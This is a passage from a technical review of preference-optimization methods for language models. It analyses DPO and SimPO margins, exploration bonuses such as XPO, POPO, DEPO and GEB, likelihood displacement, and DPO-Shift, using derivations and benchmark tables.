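| Mistral 7B, weaker reward model | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, stronger reward model | 72.4% | 75.4% |

These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The SimPO scores are identical to those in the RePO paper, so the table is not a new replication of SimPO. Changing the percentile within the tested ranges moved the score by about one point at most, although the recommended percentile scored best in both ranges.

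The ablation supports filtering more clearly. With Llama 3 and the stronger reward model, penalizing ratios above the target as well as below it cut the win rate from 57.5% to 21.7%, lower than the starting model's 24.0%. Completely ignoring pairs above the target gave 57.2%. The gains depended on stopping training on well-separated pairs without pulling them back together.

### The choice of judge

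Most of these conclusions rest on AlpacaEval 2 results, judged by GPT-4 Turbo and statistically adjusted for length. Zhao and colleagues' results with a second judge show how much the choice of judge matters. The figures are SimPO's lead over DPO in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama 3 70B, adjusted | Llama 3 70B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 10.0 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 0.2 |
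| Three passes, retuned | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −1.7 |

The judges GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B agree with people 68.5% and 67.5% of the time, so there is little reason to trust only the first column. The constant margin's effect on DPO also varied, from a loss of 2.4 points on GPT-4 Turbo's raw score to a gain of 1.2 on Llama 3 70B's adjusted score. An ablation with a third judge, or with human readers, could rank the components differently.

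All of these tests score ordinary answers to general requests. They don't measure how a model treats answers that the data cover poorly, or how widely it samples. They can show that a margin adds little to a win rate, but a model could become more cautious or more exploratory without winning more often.

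## The view that an opposite offset produces optimism and exploration

If penalizing uncertain answers makes training cautious, rewarding them should make a model explore. In theory, changing the offset in the uncertainty-penalized DPO loss from u_w − u_l to u_l − u_w does this. Uncertain answers then get more probability than under plain DPO, and online training can collect labels for them.

The main exploration methods since 2024 leave the DPO loss on labelled pairs unchanged and add a separate term instead of an offset. An offset affects only what a model learns from the pairs it already has, but exploration matters most when none of those pairs contains a good answer.

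### A good answer that never comes up

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with one prompt and two answers. Answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B 0.5, but the reference model gives A a probability of only e^(−1/(8β)). In each round, online DPO samples two answers from the current model, gets a label and retrains on all the pairs collected so far.

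With β = 0.01, A's probability is about 1 in 268,000, so both samples are almost always B. Comparing B with itself gives a reward gap of zero under every model, so the loss is always 0.69 and its gradient is zero. The model stays at the reference, and the same thing happens in the next round.

| β | Reference probability of A | Rounds after which A has still not appeared, with a chance above one in three |
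|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

The number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/β. A model that stays at the reference does much worse than the best model, which would give A almost every time. With β = 0.01, the best model would score 0.875 on the objective after subtracting the KL penalty, compared with 0.5 for the reference model.

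No offset inside the sigmoid would help here. When B is compared with itself, a constant margin changes the loss by the same amount for every model, and an offset tied to the answers is zero because the two answers are identical.

The problem is less severe for ordinary text than in this example, because labels on one answer also change the probability of similar answers. The example fits better when a correct answer has little in common with the model's usual attempts, as with a novel proof. The problem also arises outside the Bradley–Terry model. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove a similar exponential lower bound for a method that allows circular preferences and looks for a model that no other model can beat.

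### XPO lowers the probability of familiar answers

XPO changes online DPO in two ways. It draws one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from the reference model, and it adds a term α log π(ỹ) to the loss for every reference answer ỹ collected so far.

In the example, ỹ is nearly always B. With β = 0.01, log π(B) is almost 0 under the reference model and −37.5 under the best model. Xie and colleagues' proof allows only these two models as candidates, and the DPO loss is the same for both as long as every comparison is between B and itself. Any positive α therefore selects the best model after one round, and A appears in the next round.

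The same term would favour A even if A were bad, so the labels have to correct it. Suppose A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, and the loss contains one term α log π(B) for each comparison. Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ(g) = p + (α/β) · π(A),

where g is the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The extra term works like a small increase in A's win rate. With α/β = 0.05 and a model that already favours A, a win rate of 60% counts as 65%, and the best gap rises from 0.41 to 0.62. If A wins only 30% of the time, the small increase can't keep the gap positive. The model returns to B, and the effect of the term disappears as π(A) falls.

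The derivation of DPO explains why this counts as optimism:

1. Substituting the best model for a reward r into the objective leaves β log Z. This is the highest value, V, that any model can reach under r.
2. Line 3 of the DPO derivation then becomes V = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), for every answer y.
3. Averaging over the reference model's answers shows that V exceeds the reference model's average reward by −β times the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).
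4. Since π_ref is fixed, lowering log π(y) on those answers is the same as assuming a larger possible improvement over the reference model.

Among rewards that explain the labels about equally well, XPO therefore selects the one that implies the largest improvement. If that improvement isn't real, new labels correct the reward. XPO never estimates uncertainty directly, but uncertainty affects which reward it selects, because raising the implied reward of a well-measured answer increases the DPO loss a lot, while raising that of an unmeasured answer barely increases it.

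Xie and colleagues prove that after T rounds, XPO's best model falls short of the optimum by at most e^(2R) · √(C/T), up to further factors. Here R is the largest possible reward, and C measures how hard it is for a single distribution over answers to cover all the candidate models. C is the largest factor by which any candidate's probability for an answer exceeds that distribution's, when the distribution is chosen to make this factor as small as possible. In the two-answer example, C is at most 2 because an even split gives each answer a probability of 1/2. The same factor measured against the reference model is 268,000 when β = 0.01. The bound doesn't grow exponentially with 1/β, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

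The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the optimal model and that training finds the minimum of a non-convex loss. If the candidates are unrestricted, C can be as large as the number of possible answers, which would make the bound useless for long text.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in three rounds, each with a large batch of pairs. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates.

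| Round | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | XPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | XPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | 22.1% | 19.2% | 18.7% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 24.7% | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 29.4% | 24.9% | 27.2% |

Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so a lead of about 2 points is weak evidence. The exploration term was also very small. They set its coefficient α to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third, with β at 0.1. When the gap is zero, the DPO loss pushes up the log probability of the chosen answer with a strength of 0.05, 5,000 times the largest α. They also sampled both answers in each pair from the current model, although the theory takes one from the reference model.

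### SELM and count-based bonuses

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at almost the same loss in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Their method, SELM, gives the reward model's objective an extra term, the largest improvement over the reference model that any model could achieve. By the derivation above, this becomes a term that lowers log π on reference answers. In practice, SELM generates one new answer per prompt, ranks it with the two answers in the dataset and trains on the best and worst of the three. The trained model then becomes the next reference model.

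After three rounds, SELM had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22.2% for iterative DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the win rates were 34.7% and 33.2%. A very small α gave nearly the same results as DPO, and a large α made the model too optimistic to be useful.

Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO favours unseen answers indiscriminately, while SELM favours promising ones. Their theorem shows that the extra term lowers the probability of answers from the model with the lowest implicit reward, subject to a KL penalty. But that model is always the reference model, because the other probabilities in the formula cancel, so the theorem restates that SELM makes the reference model's answers less likely. Where the freed probability goes depends on the labels and on how the model generalizes from them.

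COPO, from *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), gives a larger bonus to answers that are rare in the data. It does this by adding an upper-confidence term to the DPO loss. If each answer is treated as a separate item, this term reduces to the count-based bonus from reinforcement learning, which is proportional to 1/√N for an answer seen N times, so an answer seen 100 times gets a tenth of the bonus of an answer seen once.

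Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so COPO trains another network to estimate a "pseudo-count" that generalizes across similar text. *AERO* (2026) uses an adapted COPO as a baseline and includes one version with a stable novelty estimate and another that updates the network from recent answers. COPO is closer than XPO or SELM to the textbook idea of optimism because its bonus explicitly shrinks as data accumulate, but it depends on the quality of the estimated counts.

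### A bonus on the probability of winning

XPO's guarantee contains the factor e^(2R), so it deteriorates quickly when some answers are much better than others. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to comparisons with weak opponents. Suppose answer A has a reward of 11 and answer B has a reward of 10. The table's last column gives the number of comparisons each answer needs before the difference between their win rates equals its standard error.

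| Opponent's reward | B's win rate | A's win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 99.998% | 75,000 |
| 9.5 | 62% | 82% | 10 |

Using the reference model as the permanent opponent, as the theoretical version of XPO does, can make most of the labels uninformative once the trained model has improved. The trained model's answers then nearly always beat the reference model's, so the labels barely distinguish one of its answers from another.

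POPO, Chen and colleagues' method, rewards a high predicted win rate instead of a high predicted value. Its bonus is α times the average of σ(g(y, y′)), where y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from an opponent called the sampler, and g(y, y′) is the implicit reward of y minus that of y′. Labels measure win rates directly, so POPO's analysis does not need to convert errors in win rates into errors in rewards. That conversion would require dividing by the slope of the sigmoid, which is tiny when one answer nearly always wins. As a result, the number of rounds needed to approach the best possible win rate against the sampler does not grow exponentially with R.

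A good win rate against a weak sampler doesn't ensure a high reward, as the table shows. The full method, SE-POPO, runs POPO repeatedly, using each run's output as the next run's sampler. If the best answer is far better than the sampler, a model that wins almost as often as the best answer must be clearly better than the sampler too. Each run therefore raises the reward by at least a fixed amount, and about R runs are enough to produce a strong opponent. If an answer's reward exceeds the opponent's by no more than 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate.

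The number of samples SE-POPO needs grows with R⁷, where R is the reward range. When R is small, this is hardly an improvement over the exponential factor in XPO's bound. Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies SE-POPO's requirement by about 2,200 and XPO's by about 3,000. But raising R from 3 to 10 multiplies SE-POPO's requirement by about 4,600 and XPO's by more than a trillion.

Computing the full bonus requires new samples from the model throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They dropped y and kept

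α · σ(−β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))).

Training maximizes this term, which makes the sampler's answers less likely, as XPO's term does for reference answers. The push weakens as the sampler's answers become rarer, because the slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 when an answer's implicit reward is zero to 0.05 when it reaches −3. XPO's term pushes log π down with constant strength.

After three rounds with Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 36.1% for DPO, 38.2% for XPO and 40.1% for SE-POPO. The differences were smaller when the reward model used in training scored answers to held-out prompts, with win rates against the starting model of 72.4%, 73.0% and 73.3%, respectively. XPO and SE-POPO also produced slightly longer answers than DPO, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their exploration terms.

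### DEPO's uncertainty radius

DEPO, introduced in May 2026, comes closest to an optimistic left shift. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take POPO's bonus and add an uncertainty estimate b inside the sigmoid. Training maximizes

Σ log σ(g) + α · average of σ(g(y, y′) + b(y, y′)).

The sum on the left is the ordinary DPO objective on labelled pairs, with no shift. The radius b appears only in the bonus on the right, where σ(g + b) is an upper estimate of the chance that y beats y′. DEPO computes b in four steps:

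1. A frozen copy of the starting model processes an answer. The method averages the activations in its last layer over the answer's tokens and compresses them to 512 numbers, φ(y).
2. The difference ψ = φ(y) − φ(y′) describes a pair.
3. A matrix V starts as λ times the identity matrix and adds ψψᵀ for each past comparison, so it records which directions the data cover.
4. The radius is b = c · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where c sets its scale.

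Suppose λ is 1 and ψ has length 1. If no past comparison had any component in the direction of ψ, the square root is 1. After 99 comparisons in exactly that direction, it falls to 0.1. The radius is therefore smaller when the data contain more information about a pair.

During training, b changes the size of the bonus's gradient but not its direction, as any fixed offset does. That size is proportional to the slope of the sigmoid at g + b.

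| Current gap g(y, y′) | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Greater uncertainty, and so a larger b, strengthens the push towards y only when the model ranks y well below y′. If the model ranks the two answers equally or ranks y higher, a larger b weakens the push. This partly fits Zhang and colleagues' aim of stopping a model from abandoning an answer after a few bad results, but it gives no extra encouragement to an uncertain answer that already looks good.

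In practice, b is also very small. Zhang and colleagues set c to 0.02 divided by the median square root among recent pairs, so a typical radius is about 0.02. A radius of this size raises a predicted win rate from 50% to 50.5% and barely changes the slopes in the table.

DEPO's simplified loss also has a sign problem. Like POPO, DEPO drops y to avoid sampling during training, but its printed formula maximizes σ(β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) + b). This makes the sampler's answer y′ more likely, whereas POPO's simplified bonus and DEPO's full bonus make it less likely. If the code follows the printed formula, the added term is closer to the supervised terms used for pessimism than to XPO's term.

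The theory also provides little support for the radius. Zhang and colleagues bound the total shortfall in win rate over T rounds. Their worst-case bound grows with d√T, where d is the number of features, and their data-dependent bound grows with √(dT/v), where v is the average squared variation of ψ in the least-covered direction. But they assume that ψ has length at most 1, so the variation over all d directions sums to at most 1, and v is at most 1/d. This makes √(dT/v) at least d√T, so the data-dependent bound can improve on the worst-case bound only in logarithmic factors, if at all. Both bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the reward parameters.

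The benchmark results are nevertheless good. The table shows the scores after three rounds with Llama 3 8B. Its last two columns give win rates against the starting model, judged by the reward model used in training.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | MT-Bench | Held-out training prompts | AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 ± 0.6% | 8.29 | 72.5 ± 0.7% | 91.2 ± 0.5% |
| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7% | 8.21 | 72.9 ± 0.6% | 91.6 ± 0.4% |
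| POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7% | 8.38 | 73.2 ± 0.5% | 92.4 ± 0.7% |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6% | 8.45 | 74.1 ± 0.5% | 92.8 ± 0.4% |

DEPO also did best on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Tests on the generated code supplied the preference labels. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained with DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones. With XPO, the next best method, it solved 58.4%, 15.2% and 9.4%, and with DPO it solved 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7%.

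The three baseline scores on AlpacaEval 2 differ from those in Chen and colleagues' paper by at most 0.05 points, much less than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues reported, so these scores may not be an independent replication. The ablation of α also suggests more noise than the error ranges show. With a tenth of the recommended α, DEPO should behave much like DPO, but its average reward on held-out prompts was −3.89, while DPO's was −2.36 and DEPO's at the recommended α was −1.94.

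The variety of comparisons that each method collected is more direct evidence of exploration. Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly the pairs spread over the 512 feature directions, where 1 is perfectly even. DPO scored 0.73, XPO 0.75, POPO 0.77 and DEPO 0.81. DEPO's comparisons were somewhat more varied, but no experiment sets b to zero while keeping the rest of the method, so it is unclear whether the radius was responsible.

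### A bonus that cancels itself

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, object that a common way of deriving these methods produces no exploration at all. The usual bonus rewards a reward function r for promising a high value, so that training the reward model minimizes

(loss on the labels) − κ · max over π of [average of r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)].

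The cancellation takes four lines:

1. The maximum inside the bonus equals β log Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers.
2. DPO replaces r(y) with the implicit reward β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so exp(r(y)/β) becomes π(y)/π_ref(y).
3. Z is then the sum of π_ref(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y), which is the sum of π(y), or 1.
4. The bonus is κβ log 1 = 0, and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

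Li and colleagues conclude that training with and without the bonus gives the same set of optimal policies. The bonus fails because the reward contains an arbitrary constant. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer raises the promised value by 10 without changing any preference, so a high promised value does not indicate which answers are worth trying. DPO's implicit reward fixes the constant by making Z equal to 1, so the bonus has no effect.

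Measuring the promised value against a baseline avoids the cancellation. Suppose β is 1, the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%. The implicit rewards are 0.47 and −0.92. The promised value is zero, as the proof requires, but the reference model's average reward is −0.22, so the promised improvement over the reference is 0.22. XPO and SELM reward this improvement.

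The proof therefore applies to the general formulation that Li and colleagues attribute to SELM and VPO, not to the losses these methods use. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix. SELM subtracts the reward of reference answers, and this baseline was already part of the objective in the 2024 paper, so the criticism does not invalidate its loss. VPO assumes a distribution whose average reward is zero, but in practice it uses rejected answers instead, which may not meet that condition. XPO has a different derivation. COPO and POPO use other bonuses, which the proof does not cover.

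The objection is stronger when developers replace the usual KL penalty with another measure of distance. If the penalty is the KL divergence from the reference to the trained model, the bonus becomes the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over reference answers. This is XPO's term with the sign reversed, and it is highest when the model matches the reference. Li and colleagues prove that the bonus pulls the model towards the reference for a broad family of such penalties. With one of them, the Hellinger distance, adding the uncorrected bonus lowered Llama 3 8B's win rate from 71.1% to 68.2%.

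Their fix, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model too, which offsets the pull of the penalty. For the usual KL penalty, the bonus becomes a function that falls as π(y) rises, such as −π(y) or 1/π(y), averaged over reference answers. The −log π(y) term from XPO and SELM is another such function. In practice, GEB applies the bonus only to rejected answers, so that it doesn't make the preferred ones less likely. For an answer of ordinary length, π(y) is so close to zero that −π(y) would have no visible effect and 1/π(y) would overwhelm the loss, so the implementation must rescale the probabilities somehow.

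Li and colleagues call a bonus optimistic only if it favours answers that earlier models rarely sampled. They use the reference model as a stand-in for those earlier models. Rarity is an imperfect guide to uncertainty, because a rare answer may closely resemble well-measured ones.

They trained each method for three rounds and compared its answers with the starting model's on held-out prompts, using the ordinary KL penalty.

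| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Bonus that cancels | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, range over three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The first two rows have identical scores because the two losses are the same, as the proof shows. SELM, XPO and VPO each beat DPO with at most one model, so their terms gave no reliable gain here. GEB did better, but it was tried in three versions with up to five values of κ each, which gave it more chances to score well. GEB hardly changed the variety of the text. With DPO, 84.2% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 84.2% to 84.5% with GEB.

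The gains were larger in an experiment designed to require exploration. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, which left 12,000. They trained models on these, then gave each model 16 attempts at every test problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Test | DPO | GEB, range over three versions |
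|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

This is the strongest result for an exploration term in these papers, because the training problems resemble the two-answer example and the test gives credit for rare correct answers. The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 1,000 possible answers, where the best one was hard to find. DPO settled on an inferior answer, while GEB found the best.

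### Which methods shift the loss

None of these methods shifts the DPO loss on labelled pairs. DEPO includes a term with the form of a left shift, but applies it to a predicted win rate in the bonus.

| Method | Term beside the DPO loss | Direct effect | Shrinks as evidence about an answer grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, SELM | log π on reference or newly sampled answers | lowers their probability | no |
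| COPO | bonus based on estimated counts | favours rarely seen answers | yes |
| POPO, simplified | σ(−implicit reward) of the sampler's answer | lowers its probability | no |
| DEPO, full | σ(g + b) | raises y relative to y′ | the radius does, but the bonus remains |
| GEB | decreasing function of π on rejected answers | lowers their probability | no |

Exploration can also come from the choice of answers to compare. Nan and colleagues' method, ENPO, adds a supervised term that makes the model's own recent answers more likely, which is the opposite of what XPO's term does. They call this term pessimistic and use it to keep training stable. To explore, they train a separate model to find opponents that the existing comparisons cover poorly, and they include one of that model's answers in each new pair.

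## Does a larger margin keep the model near its starting point?

If a constant margin regularizes training, raising it should keep the model closer to its starting point. If it exaggerates preferences, as the calculations for noisy labels imply, raising it should move the model further. Three measures can show how far a model has moved, and they need not agree:

- The **KL divergence** from the reference model covers all the answers that the trained model might write.
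- The **probability of the chosen answers** covers only the preferred texts in the dataset.
- The **reward gap** compares the chosen answer with the rejected one and ignores everything else.

In this example, a prompt has one chosen answer, one rejected answer and one other possible answer.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Other | Change in log ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 20% | 60% | – | 0 |
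| Model 1 | 36% | 4% | 60% | 2.20 | 0.15 |
| Model 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 2.20 | 0.26 |

DPO gives the two trained models the same loss, because both make the chosen answer nine times as likely as the rejected one. But Model 2 gives the chosen answer less than half its original probability and has moved further from the reference model. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the chosen answer's probability.

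### SimPO with different margins

Meng and colleagues trained SimPO on the base Mistral 7B with a range of values for the margin γ. As γ rose, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, while its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The reward gaps spread more widely, and the average log probability of the chosen answers dropped.

A model can get better at ranking answers while writing worse text, because ranking accuracy compares two stored answers and doesn't measure where the rest of the probability goes. Models 1 and 2, for example, rank their pair equally well. The improvement in ranking may also be specific to SimPO, since Chittepu and colleagues found none when they added a constant margin to DPO.

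The drop in log probability counts against the idea that a larger γ keeps the model near its starting point, but it isn't decisive on its own. SimPO with γ = 0 may have raised the probability of the chosen answers above its starting value, in which case a larger γ could have brought it back towards that value.

Meng and colleagues measured KL divergence for different values of β, but not of the margin γ. They measured it on held-out chosen answers, not on text written by the trained model. Models trained with SimPO stayed fairly close to the starting model, even though the loss has no reference model. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the small learning rate, the varied data and the tendency of language models to retain what they already know, and don't mention the margin.

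Raising β reduced the divergence for both methods, more sharply for DPO. SimPO's target lead in average log probability is γ/β, so with γ = 1, raising β from 2 to 10 cuts the target from 0.5 to 0.1. If γ stayed fixed in these runs, the SimPO model moved less when its target lead was smaller, which is weak evidence against the idea that a larger margin keeps the model near its starting point. But β also controls how abruptly training on a pair stops, so the comparison doesn't isolate the margin's effect.

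### Training without a reference model

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) contains the clearest test of margins and learning rates together. It examines whether SimPO's underlying objective, which rewards varied output (high entropy) instead of closeness to a reference model, also works online.

They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. The reward included either the usual KL penalty or an entropy bonus at one of six strengths. GPT-4o mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. In the table, "over-optimized" means that training kept optimizing the reward model's score while the summaries got worse.

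| Model size | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | over-optimized | stable at 10⁻⁷ | stable |
| 2.8B | over-optimized | over-optimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | stable |
| 6.9B | over-optimized | stable at 10⁻⁷ | stable |

The entropy bonus doesn't explain why some runs stayed stable. At the lower learning rate, the 1B model did about as well without it, and entropy fell in the stable runs but rose in the over-optimized ones. Each setting had only one run, so the odd result for the middle size could be chance.

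Çağatan and Akgün attribute the problem to the lack of anything pulling the model back toward its reference. A KL penalty grows as the model drifts from its reference, whereas an entropy bonus gives an answer a larger reward as its probability shrinks. Limiting the size of each update did not stabilize the 2.8B model. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it penalized entropy, stabilized the 1B model at the higher learning rate with two of the six strengths, but no strength they tried worked for the 2.8B model.

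These runs also show that KL divergence is an imperfect measure of damage. The 2.8B model over-optimized at divergences similar to those the 1B and 6.9B models reached without over-optimizing.

None of the online runs included a margin, so they can't show whether a margin would have helped. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed margin helps stabilize offline training by replacing the margin that a reference model supplies in DPO. As evidence, they show that the reference model's log ratio between chosen and rejected answers stayed within a narrow range during DPO training. But they plotted batch averages, which hide most of the variation between pairs. In the CPO experiments, for example, the log ratios had a standard deviation of 47, and averaging 64 independent pairs would cut that to about 6.

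### A larger margin at two learning rates

Çağatan and Akgün's offline experiment suggests the opposite. They trained the 1B model with SimPO on the same summarization task, using values of γ from 0 to 2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and from 0 to 1 at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

At the higher learning rate, which works well for DPO, every SimPO model over-optimized, including the one with no margin. The log probabilities of the answers fell sharply, and larger margins made the problem worse. At the lower rate, SimPO performed much better, and Çağatan and Akgün found that a suitable margin helped the model learn. They conclude that stability depends on the learning rate, margin and model capacity together. They ran each setting once and did not report KL divergence for each margin.

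The learning rate can hide a margin's effect, as a short calculation shows. Suppose again that a gap starts at zero, but now grows at a speed equal to its gradient weight times the learning rate. The table gives the gap after the same number of steps.

| Learning rate | No margin | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.18 | 3.00 | 3.84 |
| One fifth | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.52 |

A larger margin widens the gap at either rate. But the run with m = 2 and the low rate ends with a smaller gap than the run with no margin and the full rate, so comparing only those two runs would suggest that the margin limits movement. The low rate also reduces the difference between no margin and m = 1 from 0.82 to 0.39, which makes the margin's effect easier to miss in a noisy experiment.

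This matters for published comparisons because developers often tune the learning rate separately for each method. If a large margin and a high learning rate both push the model too far from the reference, tuning will tend to pair large margins with low rates. Models trained with large and small margins could then end up equally close to the reference, even though a larger margin by itself tends to move the model further away.

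### Why both probabilities can fall

A larger margin can lower the probability of the chosen answer, even though raising that probability would reduce the loss. This can happen because the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers depend on the same model weights. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out when it happens in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*. They build on an explanation called gradient entanglement, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues (not the group behind HyPO).

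Let s_w be the gradient of the chosen answer's log probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, and let s_l be the same for the rejected answer. A training step moves the weights along d_w·s_w − d_l·s_l, where the loss determines the coefficients d_w and d_l. For a small step, the two log probabilities change in proportion to:

- chosen: d_w·‖s_w‖² − d_l·(s_w·s_l)
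- rejected: d_w·(s_w·s_l) − d_l·‖s_l‖²

The product s_w·s_l measures how much the gradients overlap. When it is positive, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen one's. Chen and colleagues found that it is usually positive, as expected for two answers to the same prompt. In one UltraFeedback pair, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and only the chosen one adds that Dan is the protagonist. Making "coke" and "cooler" less likely in one answer tends to make them less likely in the other.

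Training also pushes the chosen answer's probability up directly, so that probability falls only if the downward pull from the rejected answer is stronger. Suppose ‖s_w‖² is 1, ‖s_l‖² is 4 and the overlap is 1.6. The table shows the rates of change when the reward gap is zero and β is 1. It includes two remedies, which are adding a supervised term of strength 0.5 and multiplying the rejected answer's implicit reward by 0.6.

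| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.30 | −1.20 | +0.90 |
| DPO with a constant margin of 1 | −0.44 | −1.75 | +1.32 |
| DPO with a supervised term on the chosen answer | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| DPO with the rejected reward scaled by 0.6 | +0.02 | −0.40 | +0.42 |

Under DPO, both answers become less likely, but the rejected answer's probability falls faster, so the gap between them widens. Like any fixed offset, a constant margin changes the size of the step but not its direction, so it speeds up and prolongs a fall that is already happening.

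The same is true of SimPO's γ, which cancels when d_w is divided by d_l, leaving the rejected answer's length divided by the chosen answer's length. Length normalization can therefore change the direction, but γ can't. In the example, the chosen answer's probability rises only if d_w is more than 1.6 times d_l, which happens in SimPO when the rejected answer is more than 1.6 times as long as the chosen one.

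These formulas describe a single pair. In a batch, a margin also changes how much each pair contributes, and a pair that raises the probability of a given answer can lose influence to one that lowers it. Still, the single-pair result fits both sweeps, in which the log probabilities of chosen answers fell further as γ rose.

In the example, the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected answer doesn't rise when d_w/d_l lies between 1.6 and 2.5. Chen and colleagues' remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two coefficients to bring their ratio close to ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, which is 2 here. In their experiments, the chosen answers fell less often with this rescaling.

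Calibration's effect on benchmark scores depended on the original run. With Mistral 7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, but SimPO's only from 36.36% to 36.37%. The uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, about what random guessing would score on its mostly four-choice science questions, so the model's training had probably failed. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 0.5 points for DPO and 0.3 for SimPO.

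### Trading part of the gap for probability

DPO-Shift is the method that scales the rejected reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use the loss

−log σ(reward_w − f · reward_l),

with f usually between 0 and 1. The name refers to a shift in the probabilities of chosen answers, since the method adds no constant to the loss. The expression inside the sigmoid equals g + (1 − f) · reward_l. Once the rejected answer's reward is negative, this extra term raises the gradient weight, as a right shift does. But unlike a fixed offset it has its own gradient, which weakens the push against the rejected answer.

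Yang and colleagues compare one training step under this loss with one under DPO. The change in the chosen answer's log probability differs by 1 − f times a quantity with the same sign as the gradient overlap. The change in a smoothed measure of ranking accuracy differs by 1 − f times a second quantity, which is negative when the overlap is smaller than ‖s_l‖². On the UltraFeedback test pairs, with Llama 3 8B before preference training, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. Scaling down the rejected reward should therefore make most chosen answers more likely, and most gaps narrower, than DPO would.

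As expected, models trained with a smaller f gave chosen answers higher probabilities and had lower ranking accuracy. Setting f to 1.05 quickly made Llama 3 produce unreadable text. The table gives MT-Bench scores, judged by GPT-4o.

| Scale f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

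Making the chosen answers more probable did not reliably improve the text. With f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so the typical token was about four times as likely. Yet at that setting Llama 3 scored slightly lower on MT-Bench than it did with DPO, and Qwen 2 scored the same. Yang and colleagues found clearer gains when a language model judged answers partly by their similarity to a reference answer, but that test favours a model that stays close to the chosen answers.

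### Adding anchors to a margin

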